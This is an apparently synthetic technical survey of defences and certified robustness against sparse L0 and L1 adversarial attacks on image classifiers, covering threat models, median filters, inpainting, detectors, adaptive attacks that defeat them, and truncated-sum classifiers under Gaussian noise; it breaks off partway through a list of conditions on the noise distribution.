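# Defences and certified robustness against sparse (L0 and L1) adversarial attacks

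## What sparse attacks may do and what a defence must show

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. In image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, most research concerns attacks that change every pixel by an amount too small to see. A sparse attack instead changes only a few pixels, often drastically. The changes are visible as scattered dots, but they do not alter what the picture shows. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical counterparts.

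Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to sparse attacks. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) raised a standard network's error on ImageNet photographs to 98.2% by changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each. Some defences clean the picture before the model classifies it. Others limit how much any one pixel can affect the answer, or train the model on attacked pictures. Still others aim to prove that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. Comparing these defences requires stating exactly what the attacker may do.

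### The L0 and L1 threat models

The threat model specifies the attacker's goal (any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer), the attacker's knowledge, and the set of allowed changes. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute with them, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the scores.

Take an image x with V pixels and C colour channels, every value lying between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and three channels, so 3,072 coordinates. A 28 × 28 greyscale picture has 784 pixels and just as many coordinates. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, write the L0 set as follows (the budget here bears the letter k):

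B₀(x, k) = { x′ with all values in [0, 1] : x′ differs from x in at most k pixels }

A pixel counts as changed if any of its channels changes, by any amount. The L0 "norm" counts non-zero entries, so it stays the same if every change doubles in size, which is why it is not a true norm. Only the valid range limits the size of a change, so a black pixel may turn white. Attacks use this full range. For example, Sparse-RS, the random-search attack of Croce and colleagues, gives every changed pixel one of the eight extreme colours, with each channel at exactly 0 or 1.

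Some papers count coordinates instead of pixels, and Croce and colleagues warn that the two threat models are not directly comparable. An attack on 24 coordinates changes at most 24 pixels, while an attack on 24 pixels may change 72 coordinates. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained for L1 robustness, Sparse-RS produced an error of 81.0% with 24 pixels and 38.3% with 24 coordinates.

In the L1 threat model, the attacker may change any coordinates of the input, provided that the absolute sizes of the changes add up to no more than a budget ε. Croce and Hein (2021) stress in *Mind the Box* that the changed input must also stay in the valid range, so the attacker is limited to the part of the L1 ball inside the box [0, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of coordinates. This limit changes the steepest step an attack can take. On the ball alone, that step puts the whole budget on the single coordinate with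 the largest gradient (the gradient gives, for each coordinate, how fast the model's error grows as that coordinate changes). With a budget of 12, such a step leaves the box, because a coordinate can move by at most 1. The steepest step inside the box moves coordinates to their limit one after another, in order of gradient size, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein find that for a random image this step changes more than 2ε coordinates on average, which is more than 24 out of 3,072 at ε = 12.

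L1 attacks tend to be sparse, but they need not be. For example, an L1 attack with a budget of 12 can change all 3,072 coordinates by about 0.004 each, roughly one step on the usual 256-level scale. Zhong and Liu study L0 directly because, in earlier work they cite, a strong set of L1 attacks fooled models with non-sparse changes that an older attack could not find.

### Why the L0 set is hard to search

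A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The L1 set is convex, but the L0 set is not. With a budget of k = 1, the L0 set contains a copy of the image with only the top-left pixel altered and another with only the bottom-right pixel altered, but not their average, which has two altered pixels.

The attacker therefore makes a discrete choice of which pixels to change and a continuous choice of their new values, and the number of possible pixel sets is enormous. Deng and colleagues put the number of ways to pick five pixels from a 28 × 28 image at about 2.4 × 10¹². The same binomial formula gives about 5 × 10⁴¹ for twenty pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

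The worst sparse attack is hard to find partly because there are so many possible sets of pixels, and partly because pixels interact in a neural network, so the effect of changing one depends on which others have changed. If the model were a linear function of its input, the pixels would not interact, and the worst attack could be found without searching over sets, by computing the most damage each pixel can do within its range and changing the k most damaging pixels.

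A gradient attack changes the image in small steps. It computes the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), moves the image slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and then projects the result onto the allowed set by replacing it with the nearest point in that set. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this many times. The L0 projection is easy to compute. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) does it by clipping all values to the valid range, ranking the pixels by how much keeping each change would reduce the distance to the unprojected point, keeping the top k changes and restoring the other pixels. But Zhong and Liu report that an attack built this way gets stuck very easily. A small step on a pixel outside the current k rarely outranks the large changes already made, so the next projection usually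 undoes it.

A second problem is that a gradient gives a local, linear prediction, but a full pixel change is not local. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that the prediction for one pixel can be off by as much as λC/2, where C is the number of channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes. On nine publicly available CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 about 1,000 steps into a trial search.

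Random-search attacks don't use gradients. One of them, Sparse-RS, starts from k random pixels with random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others, queries the model, and keeps the new set only if the loss improves for the attacker. It swaps fewer pixels as the attack proceeds. On the 50-pixel ImageNet test above, Sparse-RS produced 98.2% error with access only to the model's scores, while a white-box PGD attack produced 87.0%.

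*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offers a simple model of why blind swapping can succeed among 10⁴¹ sets of pixels. Suppose that 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker, that each helpful pixel does the same damage regardless of the others, and that an attack with k = 20 needs ten of them at once. An attack that swaps pixels blindly and accepts every swap succeeds at most once in about 7 × 10⁷ steps. If it keeps only the swaps that improve the attack, it needs about 300 steps, because it collects the helpful pixels one by one. Real networks are not additive in this way, but they came close to it near the states that the attack visits.

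### Converting between L0, L1 and L2

Much of the literature on robustness uses L1 or L2 budgets, where L2 is the Euclidean length of the change. How useful these results are against an attacker limited to k colour pixels depends on how large the change can be in those norms. If all k pixels change fully, each of their 3k coordinates moves by 1, so the L1 total is 3k and the L2 length is √(3k). The attacker can reach these maxima only if the original values were all 0 or 1, because a mid-grey pixel can move by only 0.5 per channel.

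| Colour pixels changed | Greatest L1 total | Greatest L2 length | L1 total, mid-grey pixels | L2 length, mid-grey pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.5 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 7.7 | 30 | 3.9 |
| 120 | 360 | 19.0 | 180 | 9.5 |

Common training budgets on CIFAR-10 are 12 for L1 and 0.5 for L2. The usual L0 test budget is 20 pixels, and changing that many can produce a perturbation five times the L1 budget and fifteen times the L2 budget. Even changing a single mid-grey pixel to black or white exceeds the L2 budget. Training within these budgets doesn't expose a model to anything like a 20-pixel attack, and models trained this way perform poorly against one.

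An L1 or L2 guarantee can also be converted into a limit on the number of changed coordinates. If a prediction is proved stable against every change of L1 size up to r, the proof covers at most r fully changed coordinates, because changing m coordinates fully has L1 size m. The same change has L2 size √m, so an L2 radius of r covers at most r² coordinates. An L1 radius of 12 thus protects against four fully changed colour pixels, while an L2 radius of 0.5 does not cover even one fully changed coordinate. Covering every possible change to twenty colour pixels would require an L1 radius of 60 or an L2 radius of about 7.7.

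An L0 guarantee does not replace guarantees for other norms either. An attack that slightly changes all 3,072 coordinates exceeds every L0 budget smaller than the whole image, so a proof for k = 20 does not cover it.

### Training against attacks, and how defences mislead

Adversarial training builds the attack into the making of the model. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the worst-case loss small:

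minimise over θ the average over images xᵢ of [ the maximum over allowed changes δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. At every training step, an attack perturbs the images to maximise the model's loss, and training then updates the model to minimise the loss on those attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so the model learns to resist the perturbations that the chosen attack finds, which may be much weaker than the worst case.

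The attack also has to be fast, because training runs it at every step, so people may use a single gradient step. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, which Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, describe as a model fitting itself to the weak attack instead of becoming robust to stronger ones. It often appears during training as a sudden collapse in accuracy under strong attack. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) traces it to poor solutions of the inner maximisation, which arise when one large step on a sharply curved loss surface lands far from the worst point. The model then trains on examples that are not very adversarial.

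Gradient masking makes a defence look stronger than it is. The defended model's gradients are flat, noisy or point the wrong way, so a gradient attack misses adversarial examples that exist. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found gradients that point the wrong way in two models trained with Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack for L0. The predicted and true effects of adding a pixel were negatively correlated (−0.29 and −0.13), so an attacker who follows these gradients does worse than one who picks pixels at random. The standard remedy is to run a gradient-free attack as well.

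A broader remedy is the adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence filters the image before classifying it, for example, the adaptive attacker runs the filter inside the attack loop and optimises the attack against the filtered image. An evaluation that skips this step measures robustness only against attackers who do not know about the defence. This matters because, as Croce and Hein note, most proposed defences without some form of adversarial training have turned out not to be robust.

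### Bounds from above and from below

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. It differs from an attack's success rate, which papers usually compute only over the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no attack within the budget can change the prediction. An image's certified radius is the largest budget for which such a proof succeeds.

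These figures bound the truth from opposite sides. A successful attack settles that an image is vulnerable, whereas a failed attack settles nothing, since a better one may succeed tomorrow. With certificates it is the success that settles the matter: the image is safe within the budget, and a failed proof may only mean that the method of proof was too crude. For the same model and the same threat model, then:

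certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

The upper bound can be very loose. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested several attacks with k = 5 on one undefended CIFAR-10 network. The network's robust accuracy was 61.1% under an attack that fixes the order of pixels in advance, 23.5% under a projected gradient attack, and 6.8% under Sparse-RS. It fell to 5.0% when an image was counted as broken if any of four strong attack runs broke it, and that figure is still only an upper bound.

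Claims about sparse robustness rest on three kinds of evidence. Accuracy measured under attack is the easiest to obtain and applies to any model, but it is only as reliable as the attacks used.

A probabilistic certificate usually comes from voting. The defender classifies many altered copies of the image, takes the majority answer, and calculates how many votes k changed pixels could affect. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, say that theoretical L0 certification relies essentially on such votes over large ensembles, and that it takes a lot of computation. There are normally too many possible copies to classify them all, so the defender uses a sample, and the guarantee holds except with a small probability of error that the defender fixes beforehand. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure as a whole,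 and the model that classifies each copy may be as fragile as it was without voting.

A deterministic proof establishes, without any such probability, that for a given network, image and budget the predicted class scores higher than every other class at every point of the L0 set. Deng and colleagues do this by computing a lower bound on the gap between the scores. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, they split the set of possible attacks into smaller pieces and try again, and use an exact solver to decide the smallest pieces that remain.

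## Median filters, inpainting and other ways of cleaning the input

A sparse attack leaves visible marks on the picture, so one natural defence is to remove them before the classifier runs, without changing the classifier. Cleaning takes little computation, works with almost any model, and does well against attackers who don't know about it.

### How a median filter removes isolated pixels

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A 3 × 3 filter sorts the nine values in the window centred on a pixel and writes the fifth to that position in the output. It always reads from the unfiltered image. Colour images usually go through the filter one channel at a time.

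Suppose an attacker turns one pixel white (1.00) in a patch of plain sky, and the other eight values in its 3×3 window are 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55 and 0.56. A median filter replaces the white pixel with the fifth of the nine sorted values, 0.53, which removes the dot. A mean filter would output 0.58 and would also add a ninth of the error to the output of every other window that contains the dot.

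Replacing j of the values in a nine-pixel window moves the median by at most j places in the original sorted order. If the attacker controls no more than four of the pixels, the output stays between the smallest and largest of the untouched values. With five pixels, the attacker can choose the output, because setting all five to white makes the median white whatever the other four values are.

With a budget of k = 20, an attacker can control the median in many windows if the changed pixels are adjacent. In a solid block of 4 × 5 changed pixels, a window centred on a corner contains four changed pixels, one centred elsewhere on the edge contains six, and one centred in the interior contains nine. The attacker therefore controls 16 outputs, and the filter removes only the block's corners. If the 20 pixels are scattered, the attacker controls no outputs, but each pixel still lies in nine windows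 and can shift the median in each by one place in the sorted order. In plain sky this changes the median by about 0.01, but along the border between a dark object and a bright background the change can be much larger.

The median filter removes isolated dots, but the attacker can still use solid blobs or many small shifts, and the filter does not make the classifier robust to either. It also erases real detail. A line one pixel wide disappears because it fills only three of the nine positions in a 3 × 3 window. This loss matters most in small images. In *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, Dang and Matsui (2020) got better classification results on a clean photograph of a vending machine after applying 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 median filters, but this was only one photograph, and it was large compared with a CIFAR-10 image.

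### Feature squeezing, and an attack through the filter

In 2017 Xu, Evans and Qi combined median smoothing with colour depth reduction in a defence called feature squeezing. Reducing the colour depth means rounding every value to one of a few levels. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few, which is the L0 case. The classifier runs on the original, rounded and smoothed images, and a detector flags the image as an attack if any two of the three sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold.

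Xu and colleagues reported that the detector was right on 99.74% of a test set of half clean and half attacked images. Squeezing alone restored the correct answer on 84 to 100% of the attacked images. One of the two attacks was the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), an L0 attack that uses gradients to rank pixels by how much they help the attacker and changes the highest-ranked ones step by step. Both attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the squeezing.

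He et al. assumed that the attacker knows about the filter, and their adaptive attack treats it as another layer of the network. A median filter hardly hinders this attack, because each output value is a copy of one of the nine input values. The derivative is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the other eight, so the attack can backpropagate through the filter.

The attack minimised the squared L2 size of the change plus a penalty for failing to fool the model. He and colleagues drew 100 test images from each dataset and kept those the model classified correctly. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits, they tried nine filter sizes from 1 × 2 to 5 × 5, and the attack succeeded on every image at every size. With the 3 × 3 filter, which had worked best for Xu and colleagues, the average L2 distortion was 1.29, against 1.38 with no filter. With the 5 × 5 filter it was 0.612, so heavier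 smoothing let the attack succeed with a smaller change. On CIFAR-10 with a 2 × 2 filter, the attack again succeeded on every image, at an average distortion of 0.205 against 0.214 without the filter.

All of these distortions are L2 distances, and He and colleagues ran no L0 attack. Their attacker could spread tiny changes over the whole picture, which a median filter does not remove. A distortion of 0.205 is much less than the 0.9 needed to turn a single mid-grey pixel black or white. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier behind the filter is as fragile as before, but it does not measure how many pixels an L0 attacker would need to change.

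The window counts above suggest that such an attacker should change pixels in clusters. A standard L0 attack might fail here because its search is poorly suited to the filter, even if the defence is weak. Sparse-RS, for example, swaps scattered pixels. Behind a median filter, most swaps would either change nothing or move a few output values by one rank in their sorted windows, which gives the search little to guide it. An attack that moved small blocks around would probably do better.

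Colour rounding needs a different approach because a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. He et al. optimised against a copy of the network without the rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier, and repeated this from several random starting points. Even when rounding left only black and white, they found an adversarial version of every MNIST image, with an average distortion of 3.86.

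They then combined the two methods against the full detector. The attack followed gradients through the plain and smoothed branches, ignored the rounded branch, and kept only images whose final score stayed below the detector's threshold. It succeeded on every image in both datasets, with an average distortion of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the detector on average rated the attacked images as less suspicious than the clean ones, with scores of 0.168 and 0.225.

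### Inpainting suspicious pixels

A median filter rewrites the whole image, including pixels the attacker never touched. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, repair only the pixels that look tampered with. Their method uses the fact that pixels changed by L0 attacks tend to have extreme values and to lie apart from each other.

Their procedure handles each colour channel in turn, marking every value below a threshold α or above a threshold β as suspicious. It exempts pixels that are bright in all three channels, since these occur naturally in skies and other bright surfaces, and connected regions too large to be scattered attack pixels. An inpainting algorithm then fills in the remaining marked values from their surroundings.

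Zuo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked with JSMA and 1,000 attacked with CW-L0, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest set of pixels that fools the model. Every image had fooled its classifier, so accuracy before cleaning was zero. They also tried other cleaning methods on the same images:

| Cleaning method | Accuracy on CW-L0 images | Accuracy on JSMA images |
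|---|---|---|
| Compression by singular value decomposition, best setting | 44.5% | 27.4% |
| Colour depth reduced to 3 bits | 56.6% | 27.1% |
| Median filter | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Inpainting, α = 0.1 and β = 0.8 | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Inpainting, best setting for each attack | 87.3% | 96.1% |

Compression and colour rounding do poorly because they remove faint noise, while a sparse attack makes large changes. The last row somewhat overstates how well inpainting works, because it uses different thresholds for the two attacks, chosen from results on these same test images. A defender has to choose thresholds before knowing the attack, but the single setting in the row above still beats the median filter on both sets. Inpainting reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. The classifier still got 95.6% right out of 1,000 clean images that it had classified correctly before inpainting.

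None of the attackers in the table knew about the cleaning, but Zuo and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on 100 images, modelled on the work of He and colleagues. After each step of the attack, they inpainted the current image and checked whether the result still fooled the classifier, with up to ten repetitions. Only 7% of the attempts succeeded. They attribute this to a limitation of L0 attacks themselves. By the end of an ordinary attack, about 90% of the changed pixels had extreme values, and they could push that share below 80% for only 5% of the images.

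This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attack checked the inpainted image but never used it to guide the search. Zuo and colleagues left to future work any attacks that change the loss function. Their attack also tried to change as few pixels as possible, which forces each change to be large, whereas an attacker allowed to change k = 20 pixels has no reason to change fewer.

An informed attacker could also exploit gaps in the masking rules. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, the procedure never marks a value between 0.1 and 0.8, and changes within that range can do a lot of damage. It also misses clusters above the size limit. Because it exempts pixels that are bright in all three channels, it misses pure white pixels too, and white is one of the eight colours that Sparse-RS uses.

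### Recovering the picture from its frequencies

Unlike thresholds on pixel values, which are rules of thumb, the algorithm in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) comes with a theorem. Natural images are nearly sparse in frequency, meaning that when one is written as a sum of waves, most of the picture is captured by relatively few coefficients. This is why JPEG compression works. An isolated changed pixel is concentrated at one place in the image but spread thinly over all the frequencies, which makes it possible to separate it from the natural image.

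Let the image have n pixels, let s be the number of frequency coefficients that the defender keeps, and let k be the attacker's budget as before. The defender receives y = x + e, where x is the clean image and e is non-zero at no more than k pixels. The algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with empty estimates of both parts and repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the current estimate of e from y, transform the result into frequencies, and keep the s largest coefficients.
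2. Turn the previous estimate of the coefficients back into a picture, subtract it from y, and keep the k largest differences as the new estimate of e.

Compressing the attacked image would not be enough alone, because one extreme pixel alters all the coefficients that the compression keeps. A classifier trained on compressed images then labels the recovered image.

The theorem assumes that the clean image is nearly s-sparse in frequency, that the defender knows an upper limit on the number of changed pixels, and that this number is at most some constant times n/s. Under these conditions the algorithm recovers the s main coefficients, whichever pixels the attacker changed and by however much. The L2 error is of the order of √(sk/n) times the size of the part of the image that compression discards.

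How much the theorem covers depends on the constant in its proof. For a Fourier matrix, the published proof holds when 3√(sk/n) is at most 0.19, so n must be at least about 250 times s × k. Bafna and colleagues keep 40 coefficients for MNIST. At that setting, an image would need about 10,000 pixels for the proof to cover even one changed pixel, and an MNIST image has 784. The theorem describes how recovery scales in large, very sparse images, while the evidence for the defence on small images comes from experiments.

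In those experiments, recovery restored most of the accuracy lost to attacks that ignored the defence. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, JSMA cut accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8% by changing 30 pixels, and recovery raised it to 83.1%. CW-L0 reduced accuracy to zero on both Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. Recovery raised it to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST but only 72.8% on MNIST, even though the algorithm was given the exact number of changed pixels in each image.

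The theorem also concerns only the distance between two pictures, not the label. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may exist within the remaining error, so an attacker could design an image whose repaired version is still misclassified. They thought this would be hard because the algorithm is not differentiable, and they proposed starting it from random values as a further safeguard. They left the random start out of their experiments, reasoning that existing attacks did not target their defence.

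*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later broke this defence, among others. The defence poses few obstacles to gradient-based attacks. Each step of the algorithm applies a linear transformation and keeps the largest entries, so as long as the same entries stay largest, the whole calculation is linear and has an ordinary gradient. A random start adds little protection, because if the algorithm converges as reliably as the theorem guarantees, it ends up in nearly the same place wherever it begins.

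*On Adaptive Attacks* also examines a related design, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its output jumps at the slightest change to the input, which is meant to make gradients unusable to an attacker. The attack averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to smooth out the jumps. It reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 50.0% claimed in the original work to 0.16% under L∞ attack, which limits the largest change to any one coordinate.

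### Detecting attacks instead of repairing them

Detecting an adversarial image is easier than cleaning it, since a detector can reject a suspicious image without recovering the original. Zuo and colleagues trained a detector that compares each image with its inpainted version. On CIFAR-10 it detected 98.4% of CW-L0 images and 99.5% of JSMA images, with false alarms on 2.0% of clean ones. They trained it on examples of the same two attacks, although a version trained on only one of them also detected the other.

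High detection rates of this kind may result from features of the particular attacks tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags it if the class scores shift too much. Its published detection rate was 71.4% against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The detector catches standard attacks because they stop either just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class, or far beyond it, where the model is abnormally confident.

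The adaptive attack instead picked a clean image from another class and adjusted the attacked image until its class scores matched the clean image's. This cut the detection rate to 17%. Averaging the attack's objective over random noise cut it to 0%, below the false alarm rate on clean images, and the attack fooled the classifier every time. The method does not depend on the L∞ limit, although an L0 attacker may find it harder to match all the scores by changing only a few pixels.

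More recent detectors look for statistical traces that many attacks share. To avoid depending on a particular classifier or attack, some use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *USAD* that a detector of this type is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that work through the diffusion model.

The USAD detector tests batches of images rather than single images. It compares each incoming batch with a reference set of clean images, using two statistics based on the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. The first measures how widely the features spread across the batch, and the second measures how much each image's features vary when small random noise is added to the image. To set the alarm threshold, USAD repeatedly pools the two sets and splits them at random, which shows how large a difference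 chance alone produces. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less provided that clean traffic resembles the reference set, so a harmless change in the kind of images submitted can also trigger the alarm.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 against two gradient attacks, the L0 attack Sparse-PGD with budgets of 10 to 100 pixels and the L1 attack L1-APGD with budgets of 10, 20 and 30. USAD detected every batch of 50 attacked images in nearly all settings, and slightly fewer at the smallest L1 budget. Under L1, detection relied mainly on the spread statistic, which on its own detected 97.7% of batches at a budget of 10, compared with 23.1% for the noise statistic.

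These sparse attacks targeted the classifier without trying to evade the detector. In the main adaptive test, the attacker tried to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detection statistic under an L∞ limit. For batches of ten images, the spread statistic's detection rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. The combined detector still caught 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty. Because the L1 results relied on the spread statistic, which performed poorly in this test, an adaptive L1 attack would be a more informative test.

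An attacker who needs only one misclassified image can also send it among many clean ones. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean and the rest came from an ordinary L∞ attack, USAD flagged the batch only 35.0% of the time. Even when USAD correctly flags a batch, it doesn't identify which images were altered.

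## Classifiers that limit the influence of any one pixel

A defender can change how the classifier combines evidence, rather than clean the input, so that a few extreme values cannot determine its prediction.

A linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1, multiplies each coordinate xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and outputs the sign of the sum. Changing one coordinate changes the sum by the weight times the change, so in an image with values from 0 to 1, a single coordinate can shift the sum by up to |wᵢ|. If the values are unbounded, an attacker can produce any sum by changing one coordinate with a non-zero weight.

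Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study this unlimited case and put the error of every linear classifier at 1/2 when k is at least 1. This figure is too low for any linear classifier that uses its input, because an attacker who knows the right label can make such a classifier wrong every time. Only a classifier that ignores its input has an error of 1/2. They also repeat a claim from earlier work that all piecewise linear classifiers, including most ordinary neural networks, fail completely. This cannot be true as stated, because their own remedy is piecewise linear.

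### Truncated sums

The remedy is to discard the most extreme products before adding. In this theory k counts coordinates, not colour pixels. Let d be the number of coordinates, and let u(1) ≤ u(2) ≤ … ≤ u(d) be the products wᵢxᵢ in increasing order. The k-truncated inner product drops the k smallest and the k largest:

⟨w, x⟩ₖ = u(k+1) + u(k+2) + … + u(d−k)

A median filter applies a similar idea to the nine pixels in a window, whereas truncation applies it to the whole score. Suppose there are seven coordinates and k = 1, and the attacker replaces the largest product, 0.5, with −10:

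| | Products in order | Plain sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One coordinate changed | −10, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | −8.8 | 0.8 |

The attack changes the sign of the plain sum but not of the truncated sum. It still lowers the truncated sum, because truncation now removes −10 as the smallest product instead of −0.1, and removes the unmodified 0.4 as the largest.

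No attack on one coordinate could do more damage in this example. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) shows that the truncated sum of an attacked input always lies between the sum of the d − 2k smallest clean products and the sum of the d − 2k largest. In the example these limits are 0.8 and 1.7. Both are positive, so the attack cannot change the answer. Sorting the products therefore gives a deterministic certificate for a single truncated sum with very little computation.

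Truncation can cause errors even without an attack when most of the evidence is in one coordinate. If the clean products are 3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, the plain sum is 2.7. Truncation removes the 3 and one −0.2, which leaves a sum of −0.1, so the classifier picks the wrong class.

The 2021 paper shows that the truncated sum of the attacked input differs from the plain sum of the clean input by at most 8kM, where M is the largest absolute product in the clean input. This bound holds however large the attacker's values are. At least d − k products are unchanged, with absolute value at most M, so any altered product whose absolute value exceeds M is among the k largest or k smallest, and truncation removes it. Truncating the clean input changes its sum by at most 2kM, and the attack can then shift the truncated sum by at most 6kM.

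### How much an attacker can change in the Gaussian model

To find out whether any classifier could do better, Delgosha and colleagues use a model in which they can calculate the best possible error. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The attacker sees x and y and may set any k coordinates to any real values. Delgosha and colleagues scale the problem so that the vector ν = Σ^(−1/2)μ has length 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier is linear and errs with probability Φ̄(1), about 15.9%, where Φ̄(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

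Their classifier, FilTrun, has two stages. It first filters the input, keeping only a chosen set F of coordinates. It then computes the best linear weights for those coordinates and answers with the sign of the truncated inner product. If Σ is diagonal, meaning that the noise in different coordinates is independent, νᵢ is simply the mean of coordinate i divided by its standard deviation, and the error of FilTrun is at most

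1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄( ‖ν_F‖₂ − 16k √(2 log d) ‖ν_F‖∞ / ‖ν_F‖₂ )

Here ν_F is the part of ν that the filter keeps, ‖ν_F‖₂ is its length and ‖ν_F‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value. Keeping more coordinates preserves more signal, but a single large entry in ν_F increases the truncation penalty.

In the main example, Σ is the identity matrix and every mean equals 1/√d, so all coordinates are equally informative and FilTrun keeps them all. As d grows, its error approaches 15.9%, the same as without an attacker, as long as k grows more slowly than √(d/log d).

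For the other direction, they construct an attack that removes a coordinate's information about the label. Suppose the coordinate has a positive mean and the label is +1. The attacker leaves the value alone if it is negative or zero. If it is positive, the attacker keeps it with a probability equal to its density under the label −1 divided by its density under +1, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. For the label −1, the attacker does the same with the signs reversed. The resulting values have the same distribution under both labels.

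This attack also accounts for the square root. When each coordinate carries a signal of 1/√d, its distributions under the two labels nearly coincide, and the attacker needs to change it with a probability of only about 0.8/√d. Over d coordinates, the attacker makes about 0.8√d changes on average. A budget of √d log d covers nearly all the random variation around this average, and at that budget no classifier does better than guessing as d tends to infinity.

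In this example, as d goes to infinity, the best achievable error under a budget of k tends to the error without an attacker, Φ̄(1), if lim sup log_d k < 1/2, and to 1/2 if lim inf log_d k > 1/2. The theorem does not cover budgets that differ from √d only by logarithmic factors.

The sharp change at √d depends on how the signal is spread across coordinates. In a second example, one coordinate has a mean of d^(−1/3) and the rest have means proportional to d^(−1/2). The first coordinate is the most informative, yet FilTrun does better to discard it, because the guarantee then covers budgets up to about d^(1/2) instead of about d^(1/3). In a third example, the signal is split equally between one coordinate, the next two, the next four and so on. The error has no threshold and rises steadily with the exponent of the budget. At k = d^(1/4), the theorem gives an error of about 24%. In this example,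 the classifier has to discard strong coordinates to resist larger attacks, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

For any diagonal Σ, FilTrun is optimal up to logarithmic factors in the budget. Delgosha and colleagues also give bounds for correlated coordinates, but leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

These are statements about very large d. At d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the upper bound on error for equally informative coordinates already exceeds 1/2 at k = 1, which is no better than guessing. The bound for one changed coordinate falls below 1/2 only when d reaches about 30,000. The matching attack can change about 445 coordinates at d = 3,072, and the theorem guarantees an error of at least 37.5% against it. For attacks that change between one coordinate and several hundred, the theorems leave the best achievable error almost undetermined.

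### Other kinds of noise, and the distance to real images

The threshold at √d does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, consider inputs xᵢ = yμ + zᵢ, where μ = c/√d for a constant c > 0 and the zᵢ are drawn independently from a fixed, known density q with mean zero. For each coordinate, their classifier computes the log-likelihood ratio log[q(xᵢ − μ)/q(xᵢ + μ)], which measures how strongly that value favours +1 over −1. It then takes a truncated sum of these ratios instead of weighted pixel values.

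They place four conditions on the noise:

1. The density q is positive on the whole real line and three times continuously differentiable, its first and second derivatives integrate to zero, and its Fisher information I (the average of (q′/q)²) is finite.
2. For some ζ > 0, the largest absolute third derivative of log q within ζ of a random draw from q has a finite mean.
3. The same holds for the square of the largest absolute second derivative.
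4. For some constants C and γ > 0, the probability that the largest absolute first derivative of log q among d independent draws exceeds C(log d)^γ tends to zero.

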